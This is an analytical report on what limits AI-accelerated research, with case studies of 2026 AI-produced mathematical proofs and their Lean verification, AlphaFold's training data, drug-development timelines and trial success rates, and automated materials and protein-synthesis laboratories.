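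Company data could narrow this down considerably. The most useful figure would be the compute used for experiments each month, counted separately from final training runs, customer use and running AI researchers. It would show which column of the table applies. Adding the dates when staff got access to new models and when new data centres opened would also make it possible to compare months when only the supply of thinking jumped with months when only the supply of chips did. The jumps would have to be large, because the differences in the example are only a few percentage points.

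Waiting times would help show whether compute is scarce. It probably is if approved experiments wait for weeks while AI researchers produce more proposals than anyone can run, but not if chips stand idle because no experiment worth running is ready. How a company divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers is also informative, since the same chips can often do either job. The share of research compute that OpenAI's coding agents use has risen a hundredfold, which suggests that the company judged more AI thinking to be worth losing some experiments, though the trade will look worse as the share grows.

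Much of this information probably already exists. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret it.

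## Case reports from mathematics and protein structure prediction

Inside an AI company, thinking and experiments grow together, so it is hard to tell which limits progress. Pure mathematics requires thinking but no physical experiments. If experiments are the main thing holding back automated research in other fields, AI should make some of its fastest progress in mathematics. The record of 2026 fits this prediction well.

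### The proofs of 2026

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that the Erdős unit distance conjecture was the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. An OpenAI model resolved it in May, and solutions to much more famous problems followed in the autumn.

| Announced | Result | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | 88 hours, about 130 billion output tokens |
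| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture (OpenAI) | One of several hundred results released together |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (Physical Superintelligence) | Proof found on the third day of a run |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude) | About six weeks of steps leading to the proof |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | Two proofs on the same day |
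| 24 November | Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 (OpenAI) | Faster method in October, matching lower bound in November |

The best figures on time and compute are for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and sent 2.7 million messages along the way. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer can check.

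The whole effort, which also covered several other problems, used about 300 billion output tokens (pieces of text). Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, several times the $1 million prize for solving the problem. OpenAI's cost may have been quite different, since it used an unreleased model. Still, even mathematics clearly depends on a physical input, the chips that run the AI. Since it needs no experiments, chips are the input most likely to run short. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the Riemann proof.

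The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the statement by Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a generalised version on 16 November.

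The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do. A problem is NP-hard if no fast method for it exists unless a very large class of other hard problems has one too. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results in the same release, whereas Williams gives 706.

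Matrix multiplication shows a different kind of limit. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and proved that no method can have a lower one. Under that result, more thought or compute could still improve the method in other ways, but the search for a lower exponent is over, which is a complete case of the depletion that Aghion and colleagues compare to fishing out a pond.

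### Checking a proof without reading it

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this check is much more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

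The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. The volunteers confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Only the statement needed human judgement. It is a few lines long in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.

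Checking the proof was mechanical. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the entire proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to read it.

Until recently, writing a proof in Lean was slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians worked eight hours a day for five days to finish the remaining steps in a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a result known for generations.

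Wrong attempts matter much less when the test is cheap and exact. If a computer can check a million attempted proofs, a success rate of one in a million is good enough. A laboratory with the same success rate that could run 100 tests a year would need an average of 10,000 years to make a discovery. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

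This may be why models that can barely pick the better of two research proposals can still prove famous theorems. They still need some judgement, because a checker can confirm that a completed step is correct but not whether it leads towards the theorem. The agents must therefore have been fairly good at recognising promising partial results.

### Understanding, reviewing and choosing questions

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anyone knowing why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 20 pages a day, it would take 34 years to read. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively, perhaps soon.

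Almost everybody already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. The explanation matters because mathematicians expect a solution to such a problem to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Terence Tao said in an interview, which Williams quotes, that this is partly why they prize these problems. Williams thinks it's too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that help elsewhere.

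The Unique Games proof gives some idea of how long it takes to understand such a result. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered throughout. Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that she then studied it with GPT-6 Astra and colleagues including Subhash Khot, who originated the conjecture, Johan Håstad and Dor Minzer. About three weeks after the release, she was giving talks on it. OpenAI released all 372 results in a single day. If each took four experts three weeks, the total would be about 85 years of expert time, though most surely deserve less attention than this one.

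It is less clear whether a shortage of understanding slows mathematics itself. Anyone can reuse a result in Lean indefinitely, as the Simons Foundation notes, and an AI system can build on a theorem that no person understands. A lack of human understanding could therefore limit how much people learn from new theorems without limiting how many AI proves. The Riemann proof fits this view poorly, because Alpöge had to understand the simpler problem to see what to combine. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without several months of guidance from Alpöge. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes suggests that its agents needed much less help once somebody had chosen the problem.

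Reviewing is under more obvious strain. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee introduced the rules, but STOC still lists 1,665 submissions.

The committee has 99 members. If every paper got three reviews and the committee did them all, each member would have to review about 50 papers, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size in earlier years. In practice, outside reviewers do part of the work. The new rules allow at most five submissions per author and make all submissions public under their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Authors also have to record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work, for a total of 555 to 830 hours of video.

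STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because its video talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. The committee is concerned that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, leaving them unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The rule makes sense only if correct results are easier to find than people who can explain them.

Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) says the video should discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but may hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. The limit of five papers could also hurt students whose supervisors publish a lot.

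The doubling of submissions does not prove that AI wrote the extra papers, but other conferences have grown too. Submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both in theoretical computer science, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. AI can help with the extra reviewing, but it is probably better at finding mistakes than at deciding which of 1,665 correct papers matter.

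Choosing questions has been easy so far because mathematicians had spent decades agreeing on a list of important ones. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists might now be enough to prompt people to spend millions of dollars looking for it. A laboratory normally has to find out by trial and error which problems are ready to be solved.

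A short list of famous problems also leads to duplication. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, which roughly means that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent of a matrix, a simple-looking formula, using only addition and multiplication. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that the two proofs differ slightly in how many operations they show to be necessary. The second proof added much less to mathematics than the first, an effect represented by λ below 1 in Jones's equation. As the list gets shorter, more of the gains will depend on somebody thinking of new questions.

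### The data behind AlphaFold

In mathematics, a computer can check whether an AI system's answer is correct. No such checker existed for protein shapes, so AI systems had to learn from structures that experimenters had collected over half a century.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a competition to predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of about 1 ångström for the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

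AlphaFold learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. For most of these, researchers had to produce the protein, crystallize it and measure how the crystal scattered X-rays, which sometimes took years. The archive's American operator estimates that determining the structures again would cost about $100,000 each on average, or $17 billion in total.

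The final training of AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. At the list price of roughly a dollar per core-hour, this would cost about $34,000, a third of the cost of determining one structure experimentally. The salaries and failed experiments behind the final run must have cost far more, but still far less than $17 billion.

AlphaFold also used databases containing billions of protein sequences, which are much cheaper to collect than structures. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species gives clues to the shape. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlphaFold also supplied some of its own training data. An early version, trained on structures determined by experiment, predicted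 around 350,000 unknown structures, and the researchers then trained the model on the confident parts of those predictions.

AlphaFold may have depended less on the size of the archive of protein structures than is commonly thought. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained the system on smaller samples. With 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full training set, it became almost as accurate as with all of them. The archive already held about that many structures around 2000, although they were less varied than a random sample from today's archive.

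By 2020, adding one more protein structure to the archive would have made very little difference. The archive was essential but no longer the bottleneck. Once the structures existed, better neural networks, faster chips and more sequences were enough to solve the prediction problem.

### Experiments after AlphaFold

An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. If prediction had simply replaced experiments, structural biologists should have determined fewer structures after 2021. The adopters may have been more productive anyway, but the figure is no evidence that experiments became redundant.

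X-ray measurements from a crystal lack some of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and a good initial prediction can supply it. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) tested this on 215 recently published structures in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*. Using only the X-ray data and the protein's sequence, their automatic procedure produced a largely correct model in 87% of cases. The procedure saves researchers a lot of thinking and some additional experiments, but they still have to grow the crystal.

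Predictions are also less accurate than repeated measurements. In a 2024 paper, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger and colleagues found that a prediction typically differed from the experimental structure by 1.0 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6 ångström. This difference may not matter to a biologist who wants to know roughly how a protein folds, but it can affect how well a drug fits.

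The evidence on drug discovery is mixed. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues (2024) used computers to search large libraries for molecules that should bind to two receptors, then tested hundreds of them. Searches based on AlphaFold's predictions succeeded about as often as searches based on experimental structures.

In *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold's protein structures to predict which bacterial proteins known antibacterial compounds bind to. On average, their predictions were no better than chance. Using experimental structures instead did not help much, so the main limitation was the method for predicting binding.

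Even perfect predictions of protein structure would save only part of the time drug development takes. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has argued that not having a protein's structure rarely delays a drug project. If determining a structure takes six months of a twelve-year programme, instant prediction would shorten the programme by about 4%. Laboratory tests and clinical trials account for much of the remaining time.

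### A problem without an archive

Drug developers would often rather know how a cell responds to a drug than what shape a protein has. No equivalent of the Protein Data Bank exists for cell responses, and building one would be much harder. A protein usually has one main structure, or a few, whereas a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose, the time since treatment and the surrounding cells. Testing 1,000 drugs on 100 cell types, at five doses and five points in time, would mean measuring 2.5 million conditions. Testing the drugs in pairs would multiply that by about 500. The usual way to measure gene activity in single cells also destroys them, so researchers can't use it to compare the same cell before and after treatment.

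In 2025, large neural networks were not yet much use for a related problem, predicting what happens when researchers switch genes on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested several of them in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. For changes to two genes at once, none of the networks did better than a simple method that added up the effects of changing each gene alone.

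Several organisations have since tried to generate the missing data. *Tahoe-100M* (Zhang et al., 2025) measured gene activity in 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines after about 1,100 drug treatments. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative launched a project that year to collect data on a billion cells. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, measured the effects of switching off 300 genes in stem cells and offered a $100,000 prize for the best predictions.

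The number of cells makes these data sets look more complete than they are. Tahoe-100M covers about 55,000 combinations of cell line and treatment, with some 1,800 cells for each. Those cells help measure one response precisely, but they are not independent examples of how drugs work. Many of the treatments are also different doses of the same drug. The number of different drugs matters more for predicting the effect of a new one, and Tahoe-100M includes only a few hundred.

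More data does seem to help, though. The Arc Institute's State model, which was trained partly on Tahoe-100M, outperformed simple methods on large data sets in 2025. If the OpenFold result carried over to cells, a well-chosen sample might be enough, but nobody knows how large it would have to be. AI could help choose which conditions to measure, but laboratories would still have to measure them.

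### Judging from successes

People hear about these cases because they worked. A list of several hundred solved problems gives no success rate without the number the AI systems attempted. Navier–Stokes is again the most informative case. OpenAI attempted all six open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and of the six it solved only Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens went to the other problems. But failures also go out of date quickly. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six, about eleven weeks later.

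Fields that suit AI are also more likely to produce famous successes. Protein structure prediction had an archive, an agreed measure of accuracy and a regular blind competition, which fit Hassabis's conditions for a problem suited to AI. Its success therefore doesn't show that the rest of biology will go the same way.

This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it in advance as a test of dangerously advanced AI, rather than picking it after it turned out to be easy. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. The success is therefore good evidence that an expert with advanced AI can solve at least some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up the field as a whole. A count of theorems also doesn't measure their usefulness. Kovac reports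 in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical applications of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they ever come.

Measuring a speed-up also requires knowing what would have happened without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If mathematicians repair it within a few years, AI will have brought the first proof forward by those few years. If the draft can't be repaired, the gain could be decades.

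## Case reports from laboratories and clinical trials

Most sciences have neither a proof checker nor an archive like the Protein Data Bank, so researchers have to try an idea to find out whether it works. Drug development is a useful example because the industry made many of the early steps far cheaper decades before modern AI.

### What cheaper tools did for drug research

Combinatorial chemistry, which became popular in the 1980s and 1990s, lets chemists build families of related molecules at once. Jack Scannell and co-authors estimated in 2012 that it raised the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold. Robots tested huge numbers of these molecules. The cost of sequencing DNA also fell, even faster than the cost of computing.

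Yet drug research became much less productive. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. The fall came from companies spending more. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have roughly doubled since.

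One cause is the success of earlier research. When a patent expires, generic versions of the drug often sell for about a tenth of the branded price. Generics now make up over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new antidepressant has to compete with cheap ones that already work, so companies turn to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where their methods have mostly failed. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s also tested drugs on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today, though this may have been a very productive way to learn.

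Scannell also stresses how poorly laboratory tests predict what a drug will do in people. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted this well, but the drugs they helped to find are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to use those models again. Most of the diseases that remain lack good models. Researchers can propose treatments for these diseases fairly easily, but it is hard for them to tell which proposals are any good.

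Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would work in patients. An animal test passes 90% of the candidates that would work, but also 10% of those that wouldn't. Only 0.9% of the candidates that pass would work, so a company that can afford 20 human trials should expect an average of 0.18 useful drugs. Screening ten times as many candidates would only lengthen the queue for trials. If the test passed only 1% of the candidates that wouldn't work, the same 20 trials would yield an average of 1.7 useful drugs.

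Companies have too little incentive to develop such tests, because competitors benefit as soon as a trial shows that a new approach works. As of 2018, around 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials on the basis of laboratory models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

The recovery since 2010 fits this explanation. Genetics has made it easier to find the cause of some rare diseases and build good models of them. But each drug for a rare disease helps fewer patients, so the number of approvals overstates the improvement.

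Productivity might have fallen even further without the cheaper tools, so the history doesn't show that they were useless. They also mostly increased the number of drug candidates, whereas AI could in principle improve the choice among them. Scannell doubts it will soon, because its training data would come from the same unreliable models of disease. AI has improved greatly since that essay appeared, but even a more intelligent system can't learn how a drug affects patients from experiments that don't reveal it.

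### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

The early stages of drug discovery have become faster. Insilico Medicine (2026), which uses AI to choose disease targets and design molecules, says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, a molecule good enough to prepare for human trials. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. The company puts the traditional time at 2.5 to 4 years, and a 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, puts it at 3 to 5 years.

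*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, which tests a drug's safety in a small group of people. According to ProMarket, the analysis covered about two dozen molecules, and the historical Phase I success rate is about 50%. In Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, the success rate was about 40%, which is typical.

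More recent data come from IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and collects data on them. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small drug companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

| Phase | AI-discovered molecules, 2024 analysis | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (safety) | 80–90% | 75% | about 50% |
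| II (first test of benefit) | about 40% | on par with similar companies | about 40% |
| III (large confirmatory trial) | no record yet | too few to analyse | not compared |

Both samples are small. If 21 of 24 molecules had succeeded in Phase I, the true rate could be from 68% to 97%, which is still above half. The Phase II estimates are based on even fewer drugs, so a moderate improvement there could have gone unnoticed.

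Out of 100 ordinary drugs entering trials, about 50 would pass Phase I, and 20 of those would pass Phase II. With AI, about 80 would pass Phase I, and 32 of those would pass Phase II. The entire gain comes from fewer failures in Phase I, where trials are smallest and cheapest. A company with room for ten Phase II trials a year would get about four successes with or without AI.

This pattern fits how companies use AI. In Roland's data, the largest group of programmes uses it to design molecules, typically against targets that biologists already knew. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to break down too quickly, which helps in Phase I. But it won't help patients if its target matters little for the disease, and companies often discover this in Phase II. Using AI to identify better targets could raise the Phase II success rate, but fewer companies have tried that.

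Industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that as of October, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Some programmes have failed badly. According to IntuitionLabs, the software company Schrödinger stopped work on its drug SGR-2921 in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

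### Rentosertib from target to approval

Insilico's rentosertib is the best example so far, because AI helped pick its target and design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Its target is TNIK, a protein that drug developers had largely ignored for this disease.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. One Phase I trial then tested safety in 78 healthy volunteers. In Phase II, 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

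That result is promising but far from conclusive. Each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76, according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. The quality-of-life data were mostly inconclusive.

Phase III will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's timetable, which makes it possible to divide up the whole programme. (The article dates the first enrolment to September 2025, but the company only announced the trial in July 2026, so the table assumes September 2026.)

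| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | End of 2019 to about mid-2021 | 18 |
| Animal safety studies, Phases I and II, and gaps | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 63 |
| Enrolling patients for Phase III | To November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | To December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | To March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulatory review | To September 2030 | 6 |

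If everything goes to plan, the programme will have taken almost 11 years. The stage that AI sped up accounts for 14% of this time. If that stage had taken no time at all, the planned approval would move from September 2030 to March 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

Much of the remaining time is spent enrolling patients rather than waiting for the drug to work. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals for Phase III, so each would enrol only one patient every four months. If 100 hospitals enrolled patients at the same rate, enrolment would take 13 months instead of 26, saving almost as much time as eliminating the discovery stage. But this would cost more, and there may not be 100 suitable hospitals with enough patients who aren't already in another trial.

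### If discovery took no time

Rentosertib may not be typical, so it helps to repeat the calculation with industry averages. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median clinical development time at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024, so trials got slower while AI was getting much better.

IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that enrolling patients for a trial took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, mostly because the industry ran so many cancer trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that gaps between trials added about 17 months per drug, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months the following year.

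The table combines these figures into a rough typical programme. It assumes three years for discovery, a year for animal safety studies, three trials that each take the median time to enrol, and a year for regulatory review. It counts the rest of the 10 clinical years as treatment and analysis.

| Stage | Years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 3.0 | 21% |
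| Safety studies in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 | 7% |
| Enrolling patients | 4.0 | 29% |
| Gaps between trials | 1.7 | 12% |
| Treating patients, follow-up and analysis | 3.3 | 24% |
| Regulatory review | 1.0 | 7% |
| Total | 14.0 | 100% |

If discovery took no time, the programme would take 11 years instead of 14, a saving of 21%. The saving would be between 19% and 27% if discovery normally takes 2.5 to 4 years. Halving the time for enrolment and the gaps between trials would save 20%, even with no improvement in discovery. The medians come from different sets of trials, and early trials usually enrol people faster than late ones, so the shares within the clinical years are only approximate. The 21% is more reliable because it depends only on the total.

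This saving is also a one-time gain. If companies kept running the same number of trials with the same success rates, drugs would arrive three years earlier, but the industry would approve no more per year than before. To get more drugs per year, it would need more trials or better candidates. For instance, raising the Phase II success rate from 40% to 60% would yield 50% more drugs from the same number of Phase II trials, as long as companies could run the additional Phase III trials.

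### Waiting for biology and waiting for people

Drug development can take a long time because the disease progresses slowly or because an organisation works slowly. In the table, biology clearly determines only the time for treating patients and for animal studies, and even those years include some paperwork and analysis. Measuring a drug's effect on the lungs over 52 weeks takes at least 52 weeks. Researchers could use an earlier sign of benefit instead, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first have to show that it predicts how patients do later, which usually takes long trials.

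Organisational delays are easier to shorten, at least in principle. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists many of them in biomedical research. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, and getting approval for work with people or animals and agreeing on contracts for sharing data take many more months. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

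That is right about the length of a single project, but it leaves out the choice of project. If better reading of the literature stops a laboratory from spending three years on a false hypothesis, it saves far more than 5%. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness in hours, where a team might have needed weeks or months. Whether testing it was a good use of experiments depends on how often such candidates work, which one success can't establish.

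Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. To work this fast, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance, and keeps veterinarians on standby. A 24-hour experiment can't reveal slow effects, but the case suggests that spending enough money can remove much of the waiting in early research.

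Clinical trials can also go faster. In 2020, companies took Covid vaccines from design to authorisation in under a year by overlapping the trial phases and enrolling tens of thousands of volunteers within a few months. Few other diseases attract so many volunteers or so much public money. Infections were also so common that the trials quickly showed whether vaccinated people were catching the virus less often. Researchers testing a drug to slow Alzheimer's would still have to wait for patients to decline.

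### Predicted crystals and real ones

AI might speed up materials science more than clinical research, because materials scientists don't need approval to heat a powder. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 of them looked especially stable, meaning that calculations suggested they wouldn't tend to break down into other compounds. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

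Researchers can calculate that a crystal is stable without knowing how to make it or what it could be used for. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were minor variations on known materials.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was meant to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. AI helped choose recipes, and robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. The team announced in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, its speed relied partly on the supercomputers and data at Berkeley.

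At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 of GNoME's most stable crystals. Three hundred laboratories could do it in a year, so the obstacle is a shortage of equipment. Someone would then have to test which crystals were useful, for example in a battery, and that takes different instruments and often more time.

Leeman and co-authors concluded in 2024 that none of A-Lab's 41 claimed successes was a new material. Its software had misread some of the X-ray measurements. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory had probably made a known compound in which two kinds of atoms share the same positions at random. The compound looked new because the prediction had assumed that these atoms would be ordered.

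The robots evidently could make materials without much help, but the interpretation of the results failed, even though an AI system might be expected to do that part best. Running experiments faster mainly produces mistakes faster if the laboratory can't interpret its results reliably.

The best-known estimate of what AI does for materials researchers cannot be relied on as evidence. It comes from a 2024 study that reported 44% more discoveries at a large company, but MIT disowned the study in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*

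### A language model in charge of a robotic laboratory

In the most detailed recent case, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply without growing cells, by mixing DNA with machinery extracted from bacteria. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients that affect one another, so people find it hard to improve by reasoning alone.

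*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. The paper gives totals of 29,527 mixtures in one place and 36,000 in another, or roughly 160 to 200 a day. The cost of the test protein fell 40%, from $698 a gram with the best published recipe to $422, and the yield rose 27%.

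GPT-5 had help from Ginkgo's staff, who wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and reformulated some ingredients that the robots couldn't measure out accurately. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got a computer, internet access, more detailed data and a paper describing the best published recipe. The staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract in that round, so there's no way to tell how much each change contributed.

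The 40% figure also includes savings that GPT-5 apparently did not find. Cell extract and DNA make up over 90% of the published recipe's cost, and Smith and colleagues designed the experiment to use less of both by default in every mixture. With the original amounts of both and the same yield, the cheapest mixture would have cost about $530 a gram, 24% less than the published recipe.

Smith and colleagues compare the result with someone else's recipe rather than with another method of choosing the same number of mixtures. A standard statistical search with thousands of tests might also have done well. In the first three rounds, another AI model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, which again suggests AI models are not very good at judging experiments in advance.

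The biological reactions caused little of the delay. Most mixtures needed 20 hours to react, so six rounds required at least five days of waiting, or about 3% of the six months. The rest of the time went to running plates, preparing materials, improving the process and getting the next designs ready. More equipment and better preparation could shorten most of this work. Smith and colleagues point out that chemicals and disposable supplies have replaced salaries as the main cost of such a laboratory.

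The findings may not apply to other proteins. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, it produced only six of them in amounts that a standard laboratory test could detect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the improvements may also depend on oxygen levels and the shape of the container. The cheapest mixture yielded ten times as much protein in small tubes as in the plates the robots used, so a laboratory that tests mixtures only in plates could easily fail to choose the best one.

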